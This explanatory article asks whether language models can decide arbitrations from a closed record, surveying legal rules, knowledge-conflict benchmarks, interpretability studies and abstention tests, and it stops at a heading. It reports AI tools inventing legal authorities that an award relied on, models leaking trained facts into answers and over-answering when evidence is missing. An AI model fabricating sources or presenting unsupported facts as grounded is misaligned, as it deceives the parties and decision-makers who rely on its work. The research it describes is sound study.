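# Can language models be made to reason only from a closed evidentiary record?

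## What a closed record is and what counts as outside knowledge

A closed evidentiary record is a fixed set of documents, sometimes with testimony, that forms the only permitted basis for deciding facts. Courts work from such records, and so do arbitrators, the private judges whom parties to a contract appoint to settle their disputes. An appeal court ordinarily reviews a case on the material the trial court had and takes no new evidence. Outside the law, a fact-checker may have to judge a claim using only a supplied set of documents, and a researcher who tests a forecasting method on past events has to limit the forecaster to what people could have known at the time.

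Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this work. A model has a great deal of knowledge from its training, and some of it may concern the matter in dispute. Keeping that knowledge out of the decision is a technical problem, but the law settled what must be kept out, and why, long before computers existed.

### The rule and its exceptions

A party to an arbitration can contest only the evidence it knows about. When one side gives the arbitrator a document, the other side receives it too, and can dispute its accuracy, produce a contrary document or argue that it is irrelevant. Neither side can do this with a fact the arbitrator brings in privately, which the losing party learns of from the decision, if at all.

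Legal systems protect this interest in different ways, two of which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes. In 2019 the English High Court set aside an award because it rested on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. A challenger in England must also show "substantial injustice", meaning that the arbitrators might well have decided otherwise without the fault. A French court can annul an award if the arbitrators relied on decisive material that the parties never had the chance to debate. In the Quebec Superior Court's *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan repeated a Canadian legal maxim for the underlying idea, "he who decides must hear".

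Jurors may use their general experience of life, for instance that wet roads are slippery or that frightened people misjudge time, but not specific facts about the case that they learned elsewhere. A juror who visits the scene of the accident or reads about the defendant in a newspaper breaks this rule. The US Supreme Court considered a harder example in *Warger v. Shauers* (2014), a suit over a road collision. One juror had told the others that her daughter had once caused a fatal crash, and that a lawsuit would have ruined the daughter's life. The Court classed the story as general experience because it gave the jury no specific knowledge of the collision on trial. The rule assumes that people can set aside specific knowledge when a judge tells them to, which psychologists have often doubted.

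Judicial notice is the formal exception for specific facts. It allows a judge to accept without proof a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as the day of the week on which a date fell. In US federal courts, a party may ask to be heard on whether the judge should take notice, so even these facts are disclosed to the parties.

### How a language model holds facts and receives text

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next piece of a text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. If the training text contains many passages about a certain port, the model becomes likely to make true statements about that port. A fact such as the port's closure for six days in a given winter is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, and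 it carries no label to show whether it came from a newspaper, a court filing or a novel. Researchers call such knowledge parametric, because the weights are the model's parameters. A plainer name is outside knowledge, meaning facts that a model holds from training and that are not in the record.

The record reaches the model through the prompt, a single text in which an operator combines the documents, the instructions and the question. From this text the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of the answer. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and the computation starts again. The weights stay the same throughout. Both the record and the outside knowledge stored in the weights affect every word of the answer. An operator can withhold a document by leaving it out of the prompt, and can disconnect the model from web search just as easily. There is no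 such simple way to remove a fact from the weights, because much the same numbers also enable the model to parse a contract clause or compare two dates.

### A late delivery

Suppose a supplier delivers machine parts 5 days late, and the buyer claims compensation. Their contract excuses one day of lateness for each day the port of delivery is closed. The parties send the arbitrator the contract, the delivery receipt and a notice from the port authority that the port closed for 2 days. Neither party submits press reports of a 6-day closure, but the language model drafting the decision had those reports in its training text. Based on the record alone, the contract excuses 2 days and the supplier is liable for the other 3, but if the press reports counted, the contract would excuse all 5.

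The press may well be right, but the 6-day figure still stays out of the record because nobody has tested it. Perhaps the reporters included the days it took to clear the queue of ships after the port reopened, or perhaps the longer closure affected a different terminal. The buyer could have shown this if anyone had raised the figure. A closed record can therefore lead to a factually wrong decision, and legal systems accept this so that both sides have a chance to influence the outcome.

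### Four kinds of knowledge

What a model brings to the late delivery falls into four kinds.

- **Language and logic:** the ability to read the contract and subtract 2 from 5.
- **Common sense:** a ship cannot unload at a closed port.
- **General expertise:** how ports usually recover after a closure, or how commercial contracts usually treat delay.
- **Facts about this matter:** this port closed for 6 days on these dates.

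A closed record calls for record-bound reasoning, in which every fact about the matter comes from the record. Language, logic and ordinary common sense may come from training, because nobody could read a document without them. Only outside facts about the matter are plainly forbidden, and when they influence an answer that should rest on the record alone, the result is called leakage.

People disagree about general expertise. One argument for allowing it is that parties often pay for it. The Quebec Superior Court lists an arbitrator's areas of expertise first among the things that parties weigh when they choose one. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from the American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of arbitration services, presents expertise as a selling point of software. The association trained its tool on real construction awards to give it "domain-specific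 expertise". The objection is that expertise includes factual premises that nobody has tested in the case at hand. A model trained on a lot of shipping text might read "closure" in the contract to include the queue that usually forms after a port reopens, and so excuse all 5 days. The buyer might have had a good answer, such as that this port had no queue. Past awards also contain facts about particular contractors and building sites. If one of those contractors later became a party, the tool's expertise would include facts about someone in the case.

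There is also no fixed line between expertise and facts about the matter. "Ports close in storms" is common sense, "this port usually closes for about a week in a winter storm" is something a local shipping agent would know, and "it closed for 6 days in this storm" is the point in dispute. The second statement is hard to classify because it concerns no particular event, yet it would move a decision-maker towards the press reports' figure almost as much as the reports themselves would.

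The same statement can also be background knowledge in one dispute and a fact at issue in another, as a California case shows. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games on Valve Corporation's online store Steam, brought antitrust claims against Valve in arbitration, and in January 2025 the arbitrator rejected all of them. Morrow Ni LLP's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025), which LaPaglia's lawyers filed in federal court, alleged among other things that the arbitrator had handed his role to AI. As evidence, the lawyers cited statements in the award that they said had no source in the record: that the gaming platform Roblox was innovating with horror elements (which they also called untrue), that Sony and Microsoft had partnered on cloud gaming, and that there was major competition from China. A remark about Chinese game developers would pass as background knowledge of the industry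 in most disputes, but here it is a fact at issue because the strength of the competition is part of what the arbitrator has to decide in an antitrust case.

The evidence that a machine had supplied these statements was thin. The lawyers relied on the arbitrator's remark that he had used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club, on his wish to finish before a trip to the Galapagos, and on ChatGPT's assessment that the Roblox paragraph looked machine-written. An arbitrator who reads the business news could have supplied the same statements unaided. The petition also complained that the arbitrator had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share that LaPaglia's lawyers obtained during the final hearing. Rulings set the limits of a record, and parties dispute the evidence those rulings exclude as well as the outside material that gets in.

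No court has decided whether any of this happened. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on December 9, 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. It raised no question of federal law, and the award of zero dollars fell short of the more than $75,000 required for a federal court to hear such a dispute between citizens of different states. Valve says a Washington state court had confirmed the award that June. US courts will probably rarely settle such questions, because there are few grounds for overturning an award. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government for *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that the grounds are that an arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or was biased, and that courts generally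 cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

### Support and dependence

"The answer should rest on the record" can mean two things. Support means that every claim in an answer follows from the record, wherever the model got the claim. Dependence means that the model produced the answer from the record, so the answer would change if the relevant part of the record changed. Three variants of the late delivery show how an answer can have one without the other. In all three, according to the press reports, the closure lasted 6 days.

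| Variant | Port notice in the record | What the record supports | What the press reports yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 2 days | 2 days excused, 3 not | All 5 days excused |
| Silence | No notice | Length of closure not established | All 5 days excused |
| Agreement | 6 days | All 5 days excused | All 5 days excused |

In the conflict variant, a model that answers from memory produces a visibly wrong decision. In the silence variant it gives a length for the closure although no document does. In the agreement variant, nothing shows. The model can find that the contract excuses the whole delay, cite the port notice for the 6 days, and have full support for every sentence, although it would have written the same thing with a 2-day notice in front of it. The only way to find out is to change the notice and ask again. (The reverse also occurs. A model that misreads "2 days" as "2 weeks"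 gives an answer that depends on the notice and has no support in it.)

Even when the decision is right, it matters whether the model based it on the notice, because the right to contest evidence is worth something only if a successful contest can change the result. Suppose the buyer in the agreement variant had proved that the notice was a forgery. A model that took its 6 days from the press would still excuse the delay. One can argue that this doesn't matter in the actual case, since the buyer loses on a document it could see and contest. Courts often reason in this way: according to Mayer Brown, an English challenge to an award with fabricated citations could fail if the outcome would have been identical without them. But a system that ignores the notice when notice and memory agree is likely to ignore it in some later case where they differ, and the earlier correct decision will not reveal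 the problem.

The *ARIHQ* case concerned a related question about legal authorities. A Quebec care home had claimed an estimated 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a public health body, and in August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement came long after a 90-day deadline. All five legal authorities he relied on for this ruling (a scholarly article, three court decisions and an arbitral award) turned out not to exist. On April 22, 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set the award aside. It concluded that he had delegated his authority to an AI tool and given up his role of checking the result, and it ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The judge added that erroneous references or the use of AI as a drafting aid would not invalidate every award, but that here the invented authorities were central to the reasoning.

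This failure is different from leakage. The outside material was law, which a decision-maker may normally look up, and the fault was that it was fictitious. Nobody complained that the arbitrator had taken facts about the dispute from outside the record. Anyone with a legal database can expose an invented decision in minutes. A true fact from a model's training passes that kind of check, and its only fault is that it was never in evidence.

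The arbitrator told the journal *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and had only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, without meaning to alter the substance. If so, his conclusion did not depend on the citations. The court did not accept that this process was sound. It referred to an earlier appeal ruling that judges often discover a first impression is mistaken only when they try to write down reasons for it, and it thought that a closer look at the authorities might have led this arbitrator to reconsider. A model can likewise reach an answer from memory and attach a citation to the record afterwards, so checking the citation can show whether the record supports the answer but not whether the model relied on the record to reach it.

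The American Arbitration Association's tool is designed to keep a model within a closed record. It takes two-party disputes argued on documents alone, at first in construction and now also in other commercial matters. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on the credibility of witnesses. Both parties must opt in. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February 18, 2026, confine both the AI and the human arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. The software summarises those submissions, the parties comment on the summaries, and the software then drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the final version.

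The rule limits what the software may consider but does not explain how the software is kept within that limit. The parties would catch a summary that misstates their evidence when they comment on it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, however, they see neither the software's analysis of the key issues nor the draft award. A fact from the software's training would be most likely to affect the outcome in those two documents. The human arbitrator has to notice any such fact, relying mainly on the record citations. If the arbitrator misses it, the parties first see it in the signed award, when the rules let them ask only for corrections of clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

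## When the record contradicts what the model remembers

Leakage is easiest to study in cases like the conflict variant of the late delivery, where the port notice gives 2 days and the press reports 6, because the answer shows which source the model used. Researchers call such a case a knowledge conflict. They first ask a question without any document (a closed-book test) and note what the model answers from memory. Then they ask again with a document in the prompt that gives a different answer, and see which of the two answers the model returns.

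The closed-book step is easy to skip, but the result can be meaningless without it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements about capitals, authors, company founders and similar facts. Several small models almost never contradicted a false statement about who wrote a book. This doesn't show that they could set aside what they remembered, because without the statement they could not name a single author correctly. A model that had never seen the press reports would pass a test on the port closure for the same reason.

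### The early experiments

The method goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program looked for questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced that answer throughout the accompanying passage with another, usually of the same type. This is entity substitution. In one example the altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917. When the researchers asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They summarised such results in a memorization ratio:

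M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original fact and p_s the share that give the substitute, so a ratio of 0 means the model never repeated the original. The models were versions of T5, an early text-generating model from Google. A version trained on general questions repeated the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose with model size, from 60 million weights to 11 billion.

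The edited passages may explain part of this. Human graders found 84% of them fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and a passage with only one name changed still describes a war with Germany in every other respect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) contrasts the result with a later experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed fluent, purpose-written counter-evidence about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the coherence of the text, which is plausible, but did not test this directly. ConFiQA, a benchmark from *Context-DPO* (2024), added questions that require several steps, with one or more altered facts along the way. Its name refers to context-faithfulness, researchers' term for keeping to the supplied text.

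*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, using documents altered to varying degrees, for example by multiplying a dose by factors from 0.1 to 10. When a model's closed-book answer was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Wu and colleagues counted following the document as the error, since they wanted models to notice mistakes in what a search engine returns. Claude Opus was the best of their six models by that standard, but would have been the worst at drafting an award on a closed record. However, the researchers mostly used a general-purpose prompt for answering from retrieved documents, and a stricter instruction might have changed the order.

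### Copying a fact and reasoning from it

All of those models are now out of date, and newer ones almost always copy a statement in the prompt that contradicts what they remember. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and put one sentence containing a wrong answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98%, DeepSeek V3 about 96% and Llama 4 Maverick about 85%. If the prompt contained the port notice and the question "How long was the port closed?", most of these models would very probably answer 2 days.

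To draft an award, the model also has to carry the 2 days into the contract clause, subtract them from 5 and work out the compensation. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a benchmark that tests this kind of reasoning from supplied facts. Its 1,500 problems cover chains of facts from the database Wikidata, programming tasks that rely on external software libraries, and mathematics. For each problem, the researchers listed the facts a solution needs and asked the model for each one ten times. They then gave it the correct versions of the facts it had got wrong and set the full problem. One question asks for the birthplace of the UK prime minister's spouse. A model trained on older text starts from Rishi Sunak, so the researchers supply the correction that the prime minister is Keir Starmer, which was true at the benchmark's cut-off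 in September 2025. All the supplied facts are correct, so a model has no good reason to reject them.

On the Wikidata chains, supplying the facts raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 94%, but its written reasoning contained all the required facts in only 72% of cases. Some of the omissions may be harmless. Llama-3.2 11B, a weaker model, answered 34% correctly but gave complete reasoning in only 13% of cases, so more than half of its correct answers had incomplete reasoning. Feng and colleagues suggest that such a model often reaches the right answer by coincidence rather than from the supplied fact, for instance because the former officeholder's spouse was born in the same place as the current one's.

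The researchers also tracked what happened after a first error. Averaged over the models, 8% to 15% of the required facts were the first in their chain to go missing, depending on the type of problem, and 8% to 32% went missing after an earlier failure. In the late delivery case, later steps also depend on earlier ones. If the draft quotes the port notice correctly but reverts to 6 days when it applies the clause, the excused days, the liability and the compensation are all wrong, and the correct quotation two paragraphs earlier makes the mistake harder to spot.

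Some models did worse with longer prompts. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 problems instead of one, the share of Wikidata problems that Qwen-3 1.7B solved with complete reasoning fell from 84% to 22%, while GPT-4.1-mini's share stayed at 71%. Not every failure in TRACK comes from outside knowledge. In the programming tasks, o4-mini used all the required facts 77% of the time, but it both used them and produced a working program only 41% of the time. The gap probably reflects ordinary programming errors.

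In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) separated the effect of the conflict from the effect of the task. They identified the answer a model gave consistently across several wordings of a question, then prepared one passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party. They then used the same passages for several tasks.

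Contradiction made little difference when the task was to copy out the sentence that answers the question. When the model had to answer from the passage alone, which usually takes some paraphrase or inference, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2, added in a later version of the paper, had the widest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The passage also affected answers from memory. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89% of the time with an agreeing passage and 34% with a plausible contradiction.

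Jeripity Venkata's near-perfect scores and this 31-point gap are compatible. In the one-sentence test the model could copy the answer, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had to interpret a passage, write an explanation and choose among four options. The formats differ in other ways too, but the need for inference is probably what caused the difficulty, because in Sun and colleagues' own comparison the same passages caused little trouble when the model only had to copy. Testing whether a model can find facts in a record will therefore tend to overstate how well it reasons from them.

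Models that grade other models' answers have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading with that of human annotators on 50 answers. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 between the humans and 0.79 between the humans and GPT-4o. In one case, the passage claimed that people can treat toothache at home and listed motor oil and sandpaper among the remedies. The expected answer was that home treatment is possible. The answer being graded agreed and repeated the passage's remedies, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. A model used to check whether an award follows from the record must also reason only from that record.

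### What tips the balance towards memory

Models are less likely to give up a remembered fact if it appears often in training text. Jeripity Venkata sorted the 450 questions by how many Wikipedia page views their subjects receive, and let each model answer from memory before showing it the contradicting sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then switched to the document's answer for 95% of the obscure facts but 72% of the famous ones. The rate fell from 95% to 71% for GPT-5.5 and from 64% to 43% for DeepSeek V3, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By this measure, a model is more likely to answer from memory about a port closure that made national news than about one that only a local paper covered. But this difference may shrink as models grow. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests on capital cities, 17 of the 31 models kept to memory more often for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect disappeared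 in the two largest Qwen3 models. One explanation they offer is that a model trained on far more text stores even rare facts firmly.

Answering from memory first also made a difference. Without that earlier answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the record over the same famous facts 99% of the time. A drafting process that asks for a preliminary view before the model reads the documents would recreate the less favourable condition, as would running a closed-book test in the same conversation as the real task.

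Confidence has a similar effect to fame. Wu and colleagues measured it as the probability a model gave to its own closed-book answer, and found that the more confident the model was, the less often it adopted the document's figure. Models also adopted figures less often as they became less plausible. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted a document that gave the correct 30 mg and an altered one that gave 45 mg, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg.

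The effect of plausibility is less clear when the task explicitly limits the model to the passage. Sun and colleagues found no strong preference for plausible passages in that setting. For the port, 2 days and 6 days are both plausible, so the effect would probably be small. It could matter a great deal in other cases, because disputes often arise when something improbable has happened, and the document that records it may look like a mistake.

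Small changes in wording can outweigh all of this. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B the same false statement about a capital, its reliance on memory differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course". A coherent passage supporting the false statement made all 31 models rely more on the text. Later training to follow instructions had no consistent effect. On average, it made the Qwen3 models follow the text more and the instruction-following Ministral-3 models follow it less. A result for one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence about another model, or even about the same model with a different prompt.

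Documents in a real record also contradict each other. Sun and colleagues report an experiment by Kortukov and colleagues (2024) with real documents, in which models corrected themselves more reliably than the artificial tests suggested. But a model was more likely to keep its original answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the text, even in passing. Suppose the supplier's lawyer writes in a letter that the port was shut "for most of a week", and the buyer answers with the official notice of 2 days. The model's memory would then favour one party's version of a disputed fact. The award could cite the letter, so every sentence in it would still have a source in the record.

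### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called activations, and every layer adds to them. One part of each layer, the attention heads, moves information between positions, so a head can bring the content of an earlier word to the position where the model predicts the next word. The other part, the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time and adds associations from training, such as the one between "iPhone" and "Apple". After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

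After the model writes "the port was closed for" in the draft award, some attention heads can copy the 2 from the notice, while associations it learned in training with this port and this winter raise the score of 6 for the same position.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced such a conflict in two older models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and in GPT-2 small the copied word scored higher than the true one in 96% of 10,000 cases. They applied the model's final scoring step to the activations after each layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the true answer was strongest at the word "iPhone" and the copied one at the word "Google". Attention heads then wrote both to the last position, where the copied answer scored higher from about the fifth of the twelve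 layers. The heads that helped the true answer did so mainly by lowering the score of the copied one. Amplifying a few of these heads' attention values made the true answer come back much more often.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found that almost half of the GPT-2 prompts did not meet the closed-book condition, because the true answer was the model's top choice without the false statement in only 5,179 of the 10,000. After they removed the unsuitable prompts, the main findings held for both models. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. Copying generally declined when the prompt ended in a question instead of repeating the false sentence.

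Researchers also disagree about what the "fact" heads do. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that they suppress copying in general, whether the copied statement is true or false. If so, strengthening them would weaken a model's use of the port notice even when the notice and the press agree. Li and colleagues, as summarised by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that heads can switch between favouring the text and favouring memory when the conflict changes slightly. Single heads are therefore a poor place to look for a general way to control which one a model favours.

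In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1 8B to follow either of two instructions, to use only the supplied text or to ignore it. They then ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in this instruction and copied attention outputs from one run into the other. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch which source the model used, while the answer formed later, around layer 24. The model thus appears to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

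Within layer 16 they looked for a single direction that carries this choice. If h is the list of activations at the last position and u is a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u

This replaces the component of h along u with the chosen value c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Even with the instruction removed from the prompt, the model answered from the text when c = 6 and from memory when c = −6. The researchers counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer at both settings. The trained model scored 83% this way, compared with 95% with written instructions. The ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, which had not been trained on the task, scored 73% with the same direction, well above its score with instructions. The researchers found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

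Engineers can use such a direction to push a model towards the record, or read its value as a sign of whether the model is using the record or its memory. The direction worked better when the text contained the answer than when the model had to derive it. For example, given the statement that (5 + 1)/2 equals 7, a model can repeat the 7, but if the text only redefines 5 + 1 as 8, the model has to use 8 in the division.

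Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, compared pushing Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2 1B to copy from the text with pushing them to ignore it and recall the stored fact. A small push was enough to make the models copy. The push toward recall had to be ten times as large, worked only at the position of the false answer, and often made the output less fluent. This is encouraging for closed records, but the models also copied names from sentences unrelated to the question, which falls well short of reading a document properly. All of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and it is an open question whether the largest current models have an equally simple control.

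### Reasoning brings up more memory

Many current models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before their final answer. This gives them better access to what they remember, though it might also help them keep to the documents. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B simple factual questions without any documents, with reasoning switched on or off. The questions mostly needed no derivation, yet reasoning raised the number that a model got right at least once in up to 100 attempts, in some cases nearly doubling it for Qwen3-32B.

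Part of the gain came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the trace of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy rose from 21% to 26% on one set of questions and from 46% to 55% on another. The content of the trace helped too, because related facts make the wanted one easier to retrieve. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers added the facts from the trace to the prompt, except the one that revealed the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not produce directly, and far fewer of those it had not stored.

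A closed-book test without reasoning can therefore miss knowledge that the model will recall later, when it reasons. A model might answer "I don't know" when asked how long the port was closed, then begin its analysis of the award with the storm, the terminal and the queue of ships, and so arrive at the 6 days. No document contradicted the model in either of these experiments, so this step is an inference. The evidence from TRACK is mixed. Qwen-3 8B solved 52% of 500 Wikidata problems with complete reasoning when it answered directly and 11% when it reasoned at length, with the facts in the prompt both times. But o4-mini, a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly and, Feng and colleagues believe, has much the same knowledge.

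### Should a model follow a false document?

Most of these experiments reward a model for repeating something untrue, which Wu and colleagues do not consider a skill worth having. They point to Google's AI summaries, which told people to put glue on pizza, presumably because of an erroneous or satirical web page, and argue that models should weigh documents against their prior knowledge. Feng and colleagues add a security concern: a model that accepts whatever its input contains is easier to mislead with planted text. For a general assistant that searches the web, these are good reasons not to maximise how closely the model follows its documents.

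A decision on a closed record is a different task, because it determines what the supplier owes from the evidence both parties could contest, even if that evidence is mistaken. The model can still doubt a document when the grounds for doubt are in the record. For example, it should point out if the notice is dated before the storm or contradicted by the delivery receipt. Planted instructions are a separate matter, since a document can be evidence of the facts it reports without having any authority over how the model works.

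The model can also report the discrepancy in a note outside the award. The award would use 2 days, and the note would state that the model associates this closure with a longer period but cannot give a source. Models cannot yet reliably keep two versions apart like this. Sun and colleagues gave models one passage that agreed with their memory and one that contradicted it, and expected them to present both answers and explain the conflict. Scores ranged from 41 to 67 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored 60 when the contradiction was plausible.

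Where the note goes matters as much as whether the model writes it. In the American Arbitration Association's procedure, a note attached to the summaries would reach both parties in time for them to produce the press reports or explain them away, but one attached to the draft award would reach only the human arbitrator, who would then know something about the case that neither party had had a chance to answer.

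## When the record does not contain the answer

In the conflict variant of the late delivery, anyone who compares the award with the port notice can see that the award gives 6 days and the notice gives 2. In the silence variant, neither party files a port notice. If a model fills the gap with the 6 days from press reports in its training data, nothing in the file contradicts that figure, which may well be true.

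To catch the error, a reader has to notice that a document is missing. A single page with the right figure is enough to expose a wrong one, but showing that a figure has no source requires searching the whole file, which is slow when there are three thousand documents. A reviewer who also remembers that winter is even less likely to look.

### The outcome when a fact is missing

Unlike a historian, an arbitrator can't leave a question open because a figure is missing, and still has to decide who pays. Legal systems handle this with the burden of proof, a rule that fixes which party loses if a fact remains unproven. Usually each party must prove the facts on which its own claim or defence relies. Here the buyer claims compensation for late delivery and proves the lateness with the receipt. The supplier relies on the clause that excuses lateness, so it must prove how many days the port was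 closed. Because it has offered no evidence of this, none of the delay is excused and it is liable for all 5 days.

The supplier would have owed 3 days if the 2-day notice had been in the file, and would owe nothing if the model's memory counted as evidence. Leakage therefore changes the result more in the silence variant than in the conflict variant. The result also depends on which document is missing. If the receipt were absent instead of the notice, the buyer could not prove any lateness and would lose.

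A model that drafts the award must abstain on the factual question of how long the port closed, but it must still decide the case by applying the burden of proof. The model may take that rule from training because it is a rule of law.

Most real files contain some evidence on the question. If the buyer had written to complain that the ship "sat outside a closed port", the file would prove that the port was closed for some period, and the arbitrator would have to consider what else follows from the letter. Some procedures also let the arbitrator ask for the missing notice, so that both parties can respond to it.

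### Testing whether models abstain

A model over-answers when it answers a question although the record is insufficient. To test for this, researchers usually take a passage that answers a question and remove the answer. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) contains about 2,400 such cases, made from ten existing collections of questions. A language model rewrote each passage so that it no longer supported the answer, and human annotators agreed on the results more than 98% of the time. In one case, the passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took public transport in 2015, but the question asks which group was larger in 2009. The researchers instructed the models to use only the supplied information and to answer "unknown" if it did not contain the answer.

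All 18 models scored 14 to 68 percentage points lower than they had on the unaltered passages. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, answered 76% of the original questions correctly, close to the best score of 80%, but recognised only 7% of the unanswerable ones. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, with Llama-3.1 70B scoring about 10 points higher than the 8-billion-weight version. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

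*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalism work, and links the unanswerable part of FaithEval to the need to abstain when case materials are incomplete. The test matches the factual step well but the rest of the task poorly, because a model that correctly answers "unknown" still hasn't worked out which party loses as a result.

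FaithEval also reports separate averages for the original and altered passages. A model that scores 50% on each might handle both versions correctly for half of the questions or for none.

### The same question with and without the evidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, use a benchmark called PFaithBench. Each of its 3,344 items pairs a question with two texts that differ as little as possible, one sufficient to answer the question and one insufficient, and the benchmark scores the two versions together. One question asks in what year Massachusetts first made schooling compulsory. The sufficient text mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient text omits only those four words.

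The items come from three kinds of source. For 1,000 multi-hop questions, which require facts from several passages, the researchers replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For 762 questions on a single passage, a language model removed or blurred the answer. The other 791 questions each appear with two texts, one true and one altered to contradict the real world, and each text has a counterpart without enough information to answer the question. Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten texts and discarded more than a fifth of them.

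The multi-hop questions most resemble the silence variant, in which the file contains the contract and the receipt but lacks one necessary document.

Let y⁺ be the model's answer when the text is sufficient and y⁻ its answer when the text is insufficient. Another language model labels each answer correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK, for "I don't know"). P is the probability of a result, estimated as the share of questions with that result.

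| Measure | Definition | In the late delivery, the model |
|---|---|---|
| Over-answering | P(y⁻ is C or W) | gives a length for the closure with no notice in the file |
| Over-abstention | P(y⁺ = IDK) | gives no length although the notice is in the file |
| Leakage | P(y⁻ = C) | gives the true length with no notice in the file |
| Decision accuracy | P(y⁺ is C or W, and y⁻ = IDK) | gives a length only if the notice is in the file |
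| Strict accuracy | P(y⁺ = C, and y⁻ = IDK) | gives a length only if the notice is in the file, and gives the right one |

The joint measures reveal failures that the separate ones miss. With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B answered 84% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it had the evidence, but it abstained on only 20% of the insufficient texts and got both versions right for 13% of the questions.

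Zhang and colleagues tested 27 downloadable models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They ran 12 of them both with and without a reasoning trace and counted each mode separately, for a total of 39. They told every model to rely only on the text, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the text was insufficient. They reported that 35 of the 39 over-answered more than they over-abstained, although their published averages give 34. The clearest exception was Olmo-3-7B, which over-answered 12% of the time and over-abstained 48% of the time. The highest strict accuracy was 64%.

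One explanation the researchers offer is that much recent training rewards correct answers and treats an abstention like an error, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. They also trained some models on paired texts, which reduced the bias.

### Reasoning and size

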